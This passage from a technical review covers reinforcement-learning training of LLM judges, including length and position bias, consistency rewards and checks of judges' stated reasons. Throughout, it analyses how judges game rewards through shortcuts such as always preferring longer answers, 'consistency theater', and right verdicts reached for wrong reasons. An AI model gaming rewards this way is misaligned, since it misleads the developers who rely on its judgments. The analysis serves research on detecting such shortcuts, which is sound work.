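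A model trained on the new scores provides better evidence. In comparisons adjusted for length, it beat a fixed reference model 37.18% of the time, up from 18.97% when trained with the original reward model, and its answers were about half as long. The improved reward model must therefore have carried some information about quality. Still, the labels on the shortened pairs came from another small reward model rather than from people, so any other bias in that model could have entered the new data.

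A correction can also reduce length bias across a collection of prompts while increasing it within individual prompts. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) tested a method that estimates how a reward model's scores rise with length and subtracts that trend. Across a set of chat prompts, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within individual prompts, the correlation grew stronger for three of the four reward models, in favor of shorter answers. On school mathematics problems, it grew stronger for all four, in favor of longer answers. A judge compares answers to the same prompt, so developers should measure length bias within prompts rather than across the whole collection.

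### Crossing style with correctness

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test that varies style and correctness independently. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that the Schrödinger's cat thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". The wrong sentence scored 4.66 with an added clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

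The benchmark has 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and a wrong answer. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every correct version with every wrong version gives nine comparisons per prompt.

| Style of the correct answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed, with Markdown |
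|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | normal | hard | hard |
| Detailed | easy | normal | hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | easy | easy | normal |

A comparison is easy when the correct answer has the richer style, hard when the wrong one does, and normal when their styles match. As *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains, a reward model that relies on content does well in all three groups, but one that relies on length or Markdown does well on easy comparisons and badly on hard ones. A judge that always chose the richer style would score 100% on easy comparisons and 0% on hard ones. Because the two groups are the same size, its average across them would be 50%, which can hide the difference.

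In 2024, even a leading scalar reward model scored only 46.6% on the hard comparisons. Judges have improved much since then, and that figure is weak evidence about those trained by reinforcement learning. The design is still useful as long as developers report the easy and hard scores separately.

Even the normal comparisons aren't perfectly matched for length. In the chat portion, detailed answers average 351 tokens when correct and 406 when wrong, and the Markdown versions average 423 and 489. The wrong answers are about 16% longer in both styles, so a judge that favors longer answers would tend to score below 50% there, and one that favors shorter ones would have an unfair advantage.

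### Cues left by synthetic errors

That difference in length probably comes from how the wrong chat answers were made. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers, which seems to have lengthened them. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem from GPT-4o and used automatic checks to find a correct and a wrong one. Those correct and wrong answers are much closer in average length, since they come from the same process.

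When a developer produces good and bad answers by different processes, the answers may differ in more than quality. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes an example in the mathematics part of RewardBench, where preferred answers often put the final result in a box, while rejected ones put it after a heading that reads "Answer". A judge could score well there by checking only the format. J1's chat pairs carry a similar risk. The worse answers respond to distorted prompts, so a judge may learn to check little besides whether an answer is on topic.

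Yang, Bao and colleagues showed that a model can come to depend entirely on such a cue. They trained a model to detect when another judge's verdict was biased, using data in which the correct answer was always the short one. A version trained only on yes-or-no labels did well on similar test data, but its accuracy fell to zero on new examples in which the longer answer was always correct. Another version, trained to imitate written analyses by a stronger model, remained accurate on the same examples. Both used supervised training, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning would also protect a model under outcome-only training.

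### Length bias before and after reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have measured length bias in the same judge before and after outcome-only training. The closest result, from *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026), combines length with eleven other biases.

The test starts with pairs labeled by people and adds a distracting feature that favors the wrong choice. For length, it makes the worse answer longer and the better one shorter. The measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the change. The table gives this share across all twelve biases for three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, along with accuracy on the original and altered pairs.

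| Judge | Correct verdicts lost | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on altered pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.9% | 71.7% | 61.4% |
| Trained on ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% |
| Trained on ordinary pairs and pairs with added biases | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% |

Outcome-only training on ordinary pairs therefore somewhat reduced overall sensitivity to these biases, which is evidence against the idea that it always makes judges more superficial. But sensitivity to length could still have increased. The untrained judge lost 36.2% of its correct verdicts when length was changed, and Zhou and colleagues don't report that figure for the trained versions. The measure also falls when a judge becomes more consistent in general, and the training began with imitation of GPT-4o's reasoning, so the improvement may not be due to reinforcement learning.

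Adding biased pairs had a much larger effect, but the judge in the last row of the table was more accurate on the altered pairs than on the originals. In both the additional training pairs and the test, most of the distracting features, such as a confident tone or attractive formatting, appear in the worse answer. The judge may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer, which would be another shortcut. A fair test would also include pairs in which the better answer has the distracting feature.

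The judge did worse with a larger share of this data. With one biased pair for every four ordinary ones, it scored 79.7% on RewardBench, close to the 80.4% it scored without any. With three for every four, its score fell to 72.3%, and its sensitivity to bias was slightly worse than at the lower ratio.

### An audit with simple rules

Developers can find many of these problems by testing how well each suspected shortcut predicts the labels. They can write the shortcuts as rules that need no understanding of the answers, such as "always A", "longer wins", "more bullet points wins" and "the answer with a boxed result wins", then compute how often each rule matches the label, both overall and within each data source. On balanced data, every rule's match rate should be close to 50%.

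A score above 50% is a warning sign, especially for a weak judge, which learns shortcuts more easily. But a rule can also score above 50% for a good reason, such as longer answers being more complete. In that case, it makes more sense to add pairs that break the pattern than to delete pairs that follow it.

After training, developers should report the judge's accuracy separately on the pairs where each shortcut rule, such as "choose the longer answer", is right and on those where it is wrong. If the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 test pairs, a judge that always chooses the longer answer will be 70% accurate overall but wrong on all of the other 300 pairs.

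| Judge | Accuracy, longer answer better (700 pairs) | Accuracy, shorter answer better (300 pairs) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| Second | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| "Longer wins" | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The first two judges have the same overall accuracy, but the first does worse than chance when the shorter answer is better. The average of the two columns is 70% for the first judge, 80% for the second and 50% for the rule. Unlike overall accuracy, this average is no higher for the rule than for random guessing.

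The margin of error depends on the number of counterexamples. With 300, it is about 6 percentage points. If a rule fits 95% of the 1,000 pairs, only 50 counterexamples remain and the margin grows to about 14 points. A stronger cue in the data therefore makes it harder to tell whether the judge relies on it, and makes it more useful to write counterfactual pairs for the test.

Shortcuts also overlap. Long answers tend to have more bullet points, so a judge that favors bullet points can appear to favor length. Pairs in which the longer answer has fewer bullet points can distinguish between these two shortcuts. They also help show whether a judge has replaced one shortcut with another after its developers balanced the data for length.

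A gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the judge uses the rule. Pairs in which a shorter answer wins may be harder, or they may be mislabeled more often. Running the same audit on the starting model helps because it tests both models on the same pairs, with the same label errors. If the gap widens during training, the judge has probably come to rely more on the rule, and changing the length of individual answers can confirm this. The comparison would also provide the missing before-and-after measurement of length bias.

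The audit needs repeating if the judge is then used to train another model, because that model's answers may become longer than any in the original test. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), which presents a large reasoning model, tried to remove length bias from its judges in advance with more varied data and adversarial examples, but these measures often failed once training was under way. The team therefore monitored length bias throughout training and recalibrated the judge whenever the model began to gain reward by writing longer answers without solving more problems.

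## Training the judge to give the same verdict in both orders

Balancing the order of the answers stops training from rewarding a fixed verdict, but a judge that already favors the first answer may go on favoring it. Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) report this problem in *MJ1*, where they trained a judge of text and images. Their labels were balanced, yet the model chose the first answer about twice as often as the second in each training batch. It chose them nearly equally often only after they added a reward for consistency. Some finished judges are far more sensitive to order than others. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order moved the score of RRM-7B, a reasoning judge, by 46.2 points on a test of instruction following, and the score of a version of RM-R1 by 11.9 points on a different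 test.

Developers have four main ways to handle order during training, each linking the two orders more closely than the one before. They can balance the order across the dataset, include each pair in both orders as separate examples, reward the judge only when it is right in both orders, or compute its advantages jointly across the two orders.

### Balanced orders and duplicated pairs

Suppose a judge always answers "A", and the developer samples 16 rollouts for each order of one pair. All 16 verdicts earn a reward of 1 when the better answer comes first and 0 when it comes second. Ordinary GRPO compares each rollout only with others in the same order, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair, even though its average reward across both orders is 0.5, no better than a coin flip's.

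Most judges are less rigid than this. If one of the 16 rollouts in the second order answers "B", its advantage is about +3.87, and training can reinforce that answer. Balanced data can therefore correct a mild preference for one position, but it has little effect on a judge that almost always picks the same position.

Including both orders of every pair makes the balance exact for each question. But the algorithm still treats the two versions as unrelated examples, so the judge that always answers "A" still gets no signal. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this option while developing J1. They trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter judge on the same 22,000 pairs and tested them on two benchmarks with objectively right or wrong answers. PPE Correctness has about 12,700 pairs, and JudgeBench has 350 harder ones.

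| J1 version (8B) | PPE accuracy, original / swapped order | PPE consistent accuracy | PPE flip rate | JudgeBench consistent accuracy | JudgeBench flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.7% / 54.1% | 30.2% | 44.1% | 32.3% | 37.4% |
| One random order per pair | 58.3% / 57.6% | 38.3% | 36.7% | 36.6% | 32.9% |
| Both orders as separate examples | 59.2% / 58.4% | 39.1% | 36.8% | 42.0% | 27.7% |
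| Reward for being right in both orders | 58.4% / 58.2% | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |

Duplicating the pairs made almost no difference on PPE. It helped more on JudgeBench, where consistent accuracy rose by 5.4 points, or 19 pairs.

### A reward for being right in both orders

J1's consistency reward is 1 if the judge picks the better answer in both orders, and 0 otherwise. The team processed both orders of a pair in the same batch so that the verdicts could be compared. A judge that always answers "A" now gets 0 instead of an average of 0.5. But if every rollout gets 0, the advantages are still zero, so the judge can learn from this reward only on pairs that it sometimes gets right in both orders.

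On PPE, the reward raised consistent accuracy by 4.8 points over duplicated pairs and cut the flip rate by 8.1 points. Accuracy within each order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4% in the original order and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the swapped one. The judge became more consistent but no better at telling good answers from bad. The share of pairs it judged wrongly in both orders grew from about 24% to 27%, so some of the former flips became consistent mistakes.

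Rewarding a judge only when it is right in both orders may encourage shortcut learning. If the judge cannot tell which answer is better and guesses separately in each order, it is right both times on a quarter of the pairs. If it instead chooses by an irrelevant feature of the answers, such as an opening heading, it picks the same answer in both orders and is right both times on about half. It can therefore double its reward on these pairs without understanding them any better.

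The JudgeBench results are less clear. Consistent accuracy rose by 3.4 points, or 12 pairs, while the flip rate fell by only 1.7 points. The version trained on duplicated pairs scored 63.1% in the benchmark's original order and 51.4% in the swapped order. The version trained with the consistency reward scored 52.3% and 64.6%, so the gap was still about 12 points but now favored the swapped order.

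Using a bigger model reduced flips more than the consistency reward did. A 70-billion-parameter J1, trained on both orders without that reward, flipped on 21.9% of PPE pairs and had a consistent accuracy of 61.2%.

### Advantages computed across both orders

Xu and colleagues changed how the algorithm compares rollouts and left the verdict-match reward alone. Their method, EIS-GRPO (equivalent initial state GRPO), treats the two orders of a pair as versions of one question. They used it to train J4R, a 7-billion-parameter judge, with 16 rollouts per order. Each rollout's advantage is the sum of two terms:

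advantage = (*R* − mean of all 32) ÷ SD of all 32 + (*R* − mean of its own 16) ÷ SD of its own 16

Here *R* is the rollout's reward and SD is the standard deviation. The first term is computed jointly across both orders, and the second is the ordinary GRPO advantage.

For the judge that always answers "A", the second term is zero in both orders, as before. The mean and standard deviation of the reward across all 32 rollouts are both 0.5, so the joint term is +1 when the better answer comes first and −1 when it comes second. Training therefore pushes the judge toward "A" in the first case and away from "A" in the second, and the judge can do both only by using the content of the answers.

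These values overstate the effect on the verdict. If the judge answers "A" with 99% probability, that probability can barely rise. The push away from "A" is also weak, because the update to a sampled word shrinks as the word's probability approaches 100%.

When Xu and colleagues trained the judge with the joint term alone, its consistent accuracy on JudgeBench stayed at 49.1%, the starting model's score. They explain the failure with a hypothetical example in which the judge does well in one order and badly in the other. The example uses simplified rewards that do not match their actual scoring scheme.

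| Rollouts | Reward | Own-order term | Joint term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in the easy order | 1.5 | +0.58 | +1.04 | +1.62 |
| 4 in the easy order | 1.0 | −1.73 | +0.28 | −1.45 |
| 4 in the hard order | 1.0 | +1.73 | +0.28 | +2.02 |
| 12 in the hard order | 0 | −0.58 | −1.23 | −1.81 |

With the joint term alone, the four best rollouts in the hard order get an advantage of only +0.28, the same as the four worst in the easy order. Training therefore does little to reinforce the outputs the judge most needs to produce more often. Adding the own-order term raises the advantage of the four hard-order rollouts to +2.02 and makes the advantage of the four easy-order rollouts negative.

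The same thing happens with plain rewards of 1 and 0. If a judge that leans toward "A" is right in 14 of 16 rollouts in one order and 2 of 16 in the other, the own-order term gives each of the 2 successes +2.65. The joint term gives each of them +1, the same as it gives each of the 14 successes in the other order, which may have come only from the lean.

Xu's team compared the methods by using each to train the same existing judge, CompassJudger-7B. They also built ReasoningJudgeBench, a larger test of 1,483 pairs covering more kinds of reasoning.

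| Training | JudgeBench consistent accuracy | JudgeBench consistency | ReasoningJudgeBench consistent accuracy | ReasoningJudgeBench consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 49.1% | 68.9% | 37.7% | 68.6% |
| Balanced orders | 52.0% | 73.4% | 41.3% | 75.5% |
| Duplicated pairs, twice the training time | 51.7% | 77.7% | 42.0% | 78.0% |
| Joint term alone | 49.1% | 69.4% | 38.0% | 68.6% |
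| EIS-GRPO | 56.9% | 81.1% | 45.0% | 80.5% |

EIS-GRPO did best on every measure. Its 4.9-point lead over balanced data on JudgeBench amounts to 17 pairs and could be partly luck, but its 3.7-point lead on the larger test makes that less likely.

As with J1, most of the improvement is in how often the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Accuracy in a single order, calculated as the consistent accuracy plus half the flip rate, was 65.3% on JudgeBench with balanced data and 66.3% with EIS-GRPO. On ReasoningJudgeBench it rose from 53.6% to 54.8%, not far above chance. The share of JudgeBench pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders also rose, from 21.4% to 24.3%.

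EIS-GRPO also needs enough rollouts to work. With 16 rollouts, 8 per order, its consistent accuracy on ReasoningJudgeBench was 40.9%, slightly below the score for balanced data with 32 rollouts. Increasing the number from 32 to 64 brought no further gain.

### Rewarding agreement itself

*Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) combines joint advantages with an explicit reward for agreement. Its method, PA-GRPO, gives each rollout +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. It also pairs each rollout with one from the other order and gives both +1 if they choose the same answer or −1 if they don't. The reward includes small adjustments for length and format.

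Two correct verdicts therefore earn 2 each, and two wrong ones earn 0 each. If the verdicts disagree, the correct one earns 0 and the wrong one −2, an average of −1, so the judge earns more by being wrong in both orders than by being right in only one.

PA-GRPO improved the judges in most tests. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B on answer pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations.

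| Training | Accuracy | Consistency | Consistent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 75.7% | 80.6% | 65.4% |
| With the agreement reward only | 75.2% | 83.1% | 66.5% |
| With joint advantages only | 76.6% | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| PA-GRPO (both) | 77.6% | 88.0% | 71.7% |

Here the joint advantage helped without an own-order term, contrary to Xu and colleagues' result. It raised consistent accuracy on three of the four judging benchmarks and lowered it slightly on the fourth. The two studies used different starting models, training data and rewards, and it is hard to say which of these explains the conflicting results. PA-GRPO's gains were smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose consistent accuracy rose from 73.7% to 74.8% on MT-Bench and fell from 45.1% to 43.4% on JudgeBench.

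Prompting alone can produce some of the improvement in consistency. The untrained Llama model was consistent on 25.2% of MT-Bench pairs when it answered directly and on 68.2% when the prompt asked it to reason first.

An ordinary swap changes two things, because the answer that was first and labeled "A" becomes second and labeled "B". Zheng and colleagues also tested these changes separately. On PreferenceBench, another judging test, their trained judge was consistent on 87.2% of pairs under the ordinary swap, which it had seen in training. Consistency fell to 62.8% when only the letters changed and 66.9% when only the positions did. On JudgeBench, it was 58.3% under the ordinary swap, 79.0% when only the letters changed and 45.5% when only the positions did. Some of the judge's apparent robustness was therefore specific to the swap used in training, so a test that uses the same swap can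 overstate how robust the judge is.

In MJ1, the consistency reward works on a partly finished judgment. The judge first describes the images, lists the claims in each answer and checks them. The program then swaps the two answers and every reference to them in that text, and has the judge write a new evaluation and new scores. The reward is 1 if the judge's preference follows the correct answer to its new position. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could in principle earn this reward with "consistency theater", a coherent account that ignores the images but still switches its preference correctly after the swap. The experiments they ran to check their reasoning used an untrained model, so they don't isolate what the reward added to the trained judge's accuracy.

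In *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), "consistency" mainly means agreement between a judge's pairwise verdicts and the scores it gives the same answers separately, rather than stability when the answers swap places. The judge first learns from worked examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to prefer sound judgments to ones biased by features such as order or length, and training ends with GRPO.

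The paper describes the GRPO reward as favoring judgments that agree across the two formats, but the formula in its appendix does not compare the judge's outputs with each other. A pairwise verdict receives 2 if it matches the stored reference scores and 0 if not. A single score receives 2 minus its distance from the reference, with a minimum of 0. Any gain in consistency must therefore come indirectly, from matching the references in both formats.

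Removing a stage lowered the judge's agreement with the reference labels on all three test sets:

| Training | PandaLM test set | JudgeLM test set | FairJudge's own benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |
| Without DPO | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| Without GRPO | 74.5% | 76.8% | 68.9% |

The fully trained judge's verdicts agreed with its separate scores 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the starting model. These ablations do not measure flip rates, so they cannot show whether DPO or GRPO reduced position bias.

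### Scoring each answer separately

A pointwise judge sees one answer at a time, so there is no order to swap. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on the same pairs they used for their pairwise judges. The model scores each answer separately from 0 to 10 and receives a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score. The training data therefore need only a preference label for each pair, with no reference scores.

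This judge can still fail to decide, because it may give both answers the same score. The table compares it with the best pairwise version the team reported at each size. A tie counts as an error for the pointwise judge, as a flip does for the pairwise one.

| Judge | PPE consistent accuracy | PPE flips or ties | JudgeBench consistent accuracy | JudgeBench flips or ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, 8B | 43.9% | 28.7% | 45.4% | 26.0% |
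| Pointwise, 8B | 53.8% | 9.4% | 57.7% | 8.0% |
| Pairwise, 70B | 61.2% | 21.9% | 60.0% | 20.6% |
| Pointwise, 70B | 65.0% | 13.7% | 60.0% | 16.6% |

The small pointwise judge may be hardly any better than the pairwise judge at picking the better response on PPE, although it looks much better. If each tie counts as half right, which is what breaking ties by coin toss would give on average, its accuracy there is 58.5%, compared with the pairwise judge's average of 58.3% over the two orders. The pointwise judge still has a small lead on JudgeBench, at 61.7% to 58.5%. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge is slightly ahead on both benchmarks.

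Sampling several scores and averaging them breaks most ties. With 32 samples, the 8B pointwise judge's accuracy on PPE Correctness rose from 53.8% to 60.7%, and the 70B judge's rose from 65.0% to 74.8%. This requires generating 32 outputs for each answer.

Pointwise scoring can also have order effects if the prompt lists the possible scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged the descriptions of the five scores in a grading rubric. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first score listed too often, while Gemma-3-27B favored the last. Averaging over balanced arrangements removed the bias, but agreement with human scores clearly improved in only 8 of 12 comparisons.

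### Does a flip mean that the judge was guessing?

Xu and colleagues interpret inconsistency as a sign that the judge "is randomly guessing". If that is right, the flip rate measures how often a judge guesses. The figures in *Will the Judge Flip?* seem to support this. Four small judges' verdicts matched the label on 60–69% of the pairs where the verdict was stable, but on only 47–51% of the pairs where it flipped.

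The second range, however, is not evidence of guessing. On pairs where the verdict flips with the order, any judge averages 50% over the two orders, whether it picks at random or always answers "A".

A better test is to repeat the question without changing the order. If flips come from random guessing, verdicts should change about as often on a repeat as after a swap. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), a study of judges that compare edited images, swapping the order reversed 60.9% of one model's verdicts, while repeating the same order reversed 10.5%. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) similarly found that Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge in the study on repeated questions but also among the most biased by position.

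*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that for two of three closed models, reordering the options in multiple-choice exam questions changed the answer about as often as repeating the question did. A flip rate can therefore include a good deal of ordinary randomness. The models replied with a single letter, so the result may not apply to judges that write out their reasons.

If a judge's verdict flips with the order because it is guessing, it should choose whichever answer comes first about as often as whichever comes second. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of twelve judges, the judges chose whichever answer came first both times in 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second both times in 4.2%, so at least part of the inconsistency was a preference for the first position.

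The flip rate alone can sometimes show that a judge has position bias. Suppose a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability *p* each time, regardless of order. Its chance of flipping is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 50%. As *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out, a flip rate above 50% therefore requires some position bias, but a lower rate is compatible with either position bias or randomness. In that study, a Gemma model's flip rate was above 50%, while those of a Llama and a Qwen model were below it.

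Part of J4R's inconsistency looks random. When Xu and colleagues sampled 30 verdicts per question and took the majority, J4R's consistent accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 56.9% to 64.9%. Voting averages out random variation, but it would not help a judge that reliably picks the first answer.

A judge sometimes flips even though it has noticed the deciding fact. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of proposals for machine learning experiments, one of which contained a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the sound proposal about 66% of the time, but did so in both orders on only 43% of pairs, so it flipped on nearly half. For the pairs that each model got right in only one order, the team had another model check whether the reasons given for the correct verdict identified the flaw. The reasons did so in 92.0% of cases for Opus 4.6 and in 75.7% for the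 weaker Haiku 4.5.

This makes a pure guess unlikely in most of those cases, though the test is easy to pass. The planted edit typically changed only about 2% of the text, so almost any explanation of the choice would have to discuss it. In one example, a model noticed the decision to exclude failed runs in both orders, but called it a red flag in one and praised it in the other.

Order can also affect a judge whose verdict doesn't change. On pairs they judged correctly in both orders, several models in Ebadian and colleagues' study reasoned for longer and reported less confidence when the sound proposal came second.

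If the verdict flips when the two answers swap places, it depends on something besides their content. That could be chance, a preference for one position, or a different reading of the same evidence. The remedy depends on the cause. Majority voting reduces random variation, while a fixed preference for one position calls for training that compares the two orders.

### A consistent shortcut keeps its reward

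A judge that always picks the longer answer passes the swap test, so a reward based on that test cannot discourage this shortcut. The table below shows the average reward that five hypothetical judges would receive on order-balanced data, under the ordinary verdict-match reward and under a reward given only when the judge is right in both orders.

| Judge | Verdict-match reward | Both-orders reward |
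|---|---|---|
| Always answers "A" | 0.50 | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Picks the longer answer, which is better in 65% of pairs | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Reads carefully, right 75% of the time, with independent errors in the two orders | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Reads carefully, right on the same 75% of pairs in both orders | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The both-orders reward removes any benefit from always answering "A", but "longer wins" keeps its full reward. The average reward for the careful judge with independent errors falls to 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, which is now less than the shortcut's. This judge would have to be right more than 80.6% of the time in each order to beat the shortcut.

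Assuming independent errors is pessimistic, because a pair that is hard in one order is usually hard in the other. A judge with 75% accuracy earns an average reward of 0.75 minus half its flip rate, so it beats the length rule if it flips on fewer than 20% of pairs. That is still hard for a small judge. J1's 8B version flipped on 28.7% of PPE pairs even after training with the consistency reward.

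PA-GRPO's agreement reward favors "longer wins" even more. Leaving aside its small terms for length and format, it would give the careful judge with independent errors an average of 0.75 and "longer wins" 1.30. Even a length rule that was right only half the time would earn 1.00, because it would always give the same verdict in both orders.

EIS-GRPO avoids this problem because it keeps the verdict-match reward, which is still higher for the careful judge than for the length rule. But it doesn't penalize a preference for length either.

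A judge can be biased by both the order and the length of the answers. On average, the judges in *PRIMEAPE* kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the answers were swapped. They chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. Training such a judge for consistency alone could make it more reliably favor longer answers. A developer who adds a consistency reward therefore still needs to balance the data by length.

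## Checking the judge's stated reasons against reference reasons

A judge that always picks the longer answer passes the swap test, but the reasons it writes for its verdict may reveal the shortcut. Researchers can compare those reasons with the ones human annotators gave for preferring the same answer. Two groups published methods for doing this in February 2026. Both also measured judges before and after outcome-only training, whereas the earlier comparison covered only finished judges.

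### Rationale consistency

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* introduces rationale consistency, the share of the human annotators' separate reasons that the judge also gives. The procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5 turns the annotators' comments on a pair into a checklist. It keeps specific faults in either answer, merges duplicates, and drops vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradict each other.
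2. The judge lists its reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. In testing, every judge lists the same number of reasons, such as five, so a longer list brings no advantage.
3. Another model, the matcher, compares the two lists. A human reason scores 1 if the judge names the same fault with the same key details, and 0 if the judge misses it or mentions it only vaguely. Partial matches score 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
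4. The two lists are then paired off to make the total score as high as possible, with each of the judge's reasons used at most once. One broad reason therefore can't count for several human ones.

The result is an average over all the pairs in the test:

rationale consistency = average of (total match score ÷ number of human reasons)

The main test set, HelpSteer3-Atomic, has 1,000 pairs, divided equally among code, general conversation, science and mathematics, and multilingual tasks. Each pair has three to seven human reasons, 4.37 on average.

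In one example, a user asks for ads for something called Tips. The ads should convey that playing in advance relieves stress, and the request sets a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred answer B. Their checklist lists three faults in answer A: it never names the product, it uses hashtags, and its ads run past 100 characters. The fourth point is a fault in answer B, which leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

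Two OpenAI models, o3 and the smaller o3-mini, chose answer B. In its quoted reasons, o3-mini said that B carries the label "Under 100 Characters", uses emoji and separates its options clearly. It accepted the label without checking the length, and it matched none of the four human reasons. o3 noticed that A breaks the limit and omits the name, and that B drops the "in advance" idea, so it scored 75%. The length check matters here because A's first ad has 119 characters with its hashtags and 95 without them.

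The best of 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

The paper uses the term "deceptive alignment" for this pattern, in which a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons. The term can mislead readers because in AI safety it usually means that a model with goals of its own behaves well during training so that its developers will not change it. The experiments provide no evidence that o3-mini intended to deceive anyone.

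### Spurious correctness

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scores each rationale as a whole instead of scoring its reasons separately. It uses a meta-judge, a model that reads the question, both answers, the judge's rationale and a reference rationale. The meta-judge extracts from the reference the factors that decided the verdict, such as a factual error or a missed instruction, and checks whether the judge's rationale explicitly names them. It then rules the rationale "correct" or "incorrect". It fails a rationale that cites poor tone when the reference cites a calculation error, or that says only that an answer is "more detailed".

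Spurious correctness is the share of correct verdicts that fail this check:

spurious correctness = correct verdicts with a failed rationale ÷ all correct verdicts

In the paper's illustration, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. Answer A offers sympathy and three short pieces of advice, while answer B explains the role of the amygdala and tells the user to practice more. The reference reason for preferring A is its empathy. If a judge prefers A because bullet points are easier to scan, its verdict is right, but the meta-judge would reject its rationale.

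Lai and colleagues also report the share of all pairs where the judge gives both the right verdict and an accepted rationale. This equals accuracy × (1 − spurious correctness). The untrained Qwen3-14B was 74.1% accurate on HelpSteer3 with a spurious correctness of 40.0%, so it gave the right verdict with an accepted rationale on 44.5% of pairs.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference rationales. For HelpSteer3, it merged the comments of three human reviewers into one explanation, with instructions to treat their findings as true. The other two benchmarks, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, have labels but no human explanations, so Lai and colleagues told Gemini which answer had won and asked it to explain why.

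A low spurious correctness rate is much easier to achieve than high rationale consistency. Gemini 3 Pro's spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 5.6%, although no model recovered much more than 40% of the human reasons on pairs from the same collection. A judge can pass Lai and colleagues' check by naming the deciding factors, while rationale consistency depends on the annotators' minor complaints as well. Rationale consistency also counts pairs the judge got wrong, which spurious correctness excludes.

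### Shorter on evidence after training

*Outcome Accuracy* trains judges with GRPO on HelpSteer3 preferences and reports scores before and after training for one of them. Outcome-only training lowered that judge's rationale consistency on HelpSteer3-Atomic from 0.251 to 0.211. For a pair with four human reasons, that is a drop from about 1.0 matched reasons to 0.84. On 207 creative-writing pairs labeled by a different group of annotators, the score fell further, from 0.239 to 0.168.

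The team also had DeepSeek-R1 check whether each of the judge's reasons had any of seven flaws. The examples below are invented and use the earlier question about study notes on American history.

| Flaw | What is wrong with the reason | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Style only | It concerns format, length or tone | "Answer 2 uses a numbered list." |
| Generic correctness | It claims greater accuracy without evidence | "Answer 2 is more accurate." |
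| Generic relevance | It claims greater relevance without pointing to any content | "Answer 2 is more on topic." |
| Single-sided praise | It praises one answer without comparing it to the other | "Answer 2 gives a date for every event." |
| Unfalsifiable | Nobody could check it against the answers | "Answer 2 will inspire students." |
| Non sequitur | Its conclusion does not follow | "Answer 2 has fourteen events, so its dates are right." |
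| Contradiction | It conflicts with another stated reason | "Answer 1's dates are reliable," after calling one of them wrong |

Single-sided praise rose from 17.76% of the judge's reasons before training to 61.97% after it. Reasons about style alone and reasons that nobody could check also became more common. Before training, most of the judge's reasons cited specific evidence, such as the location of an error. Afterward, more of them were professional-sounding generalities, such as saying that code "has a logical error".

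The team's explanation is that checking evidence takes effort and earns little extra reward, so the judge stops doing it and relies on easier cues. They suggest that the judge often picks a winner first and then praises it. The increase in praise is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because we can't tell from the text of a reason when the judge made its choice.

The increase in praise may also explain part of the fall in rationale consistency. GPT-5 kept only faults in the checklists, so a judge that switches from criticizing the losing answer to praising the winning one can lose points even if it has noticed the same difference. This seems to happen in one of the paper's examples, where the task was to write a list of moves for a video game character. One of the annotators' complaints was that answer B had no section on unique abilities. Before training, the judge noted that answer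 A included such a section, and the matcher gave it credit. After training, the judge wrote that answer A included all the required sections and got no credit. The later reason is vaguer, but it points toward the same difference.

In a second case, about a tool for converting Python code, the trained judge praised answer A for using a real command-line option, but according to the annotators the option was wrong or did not exist. The judge had made this serious mistake before training too. Its score fell from 25% to 0% because it lost credit for a separate point about answer B. To find out how much of the overall decline comes from wording, the team could have added the winner's strengths to the checklists and rescored both versions of the judge.

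### A larger decline at 14B than at 8B

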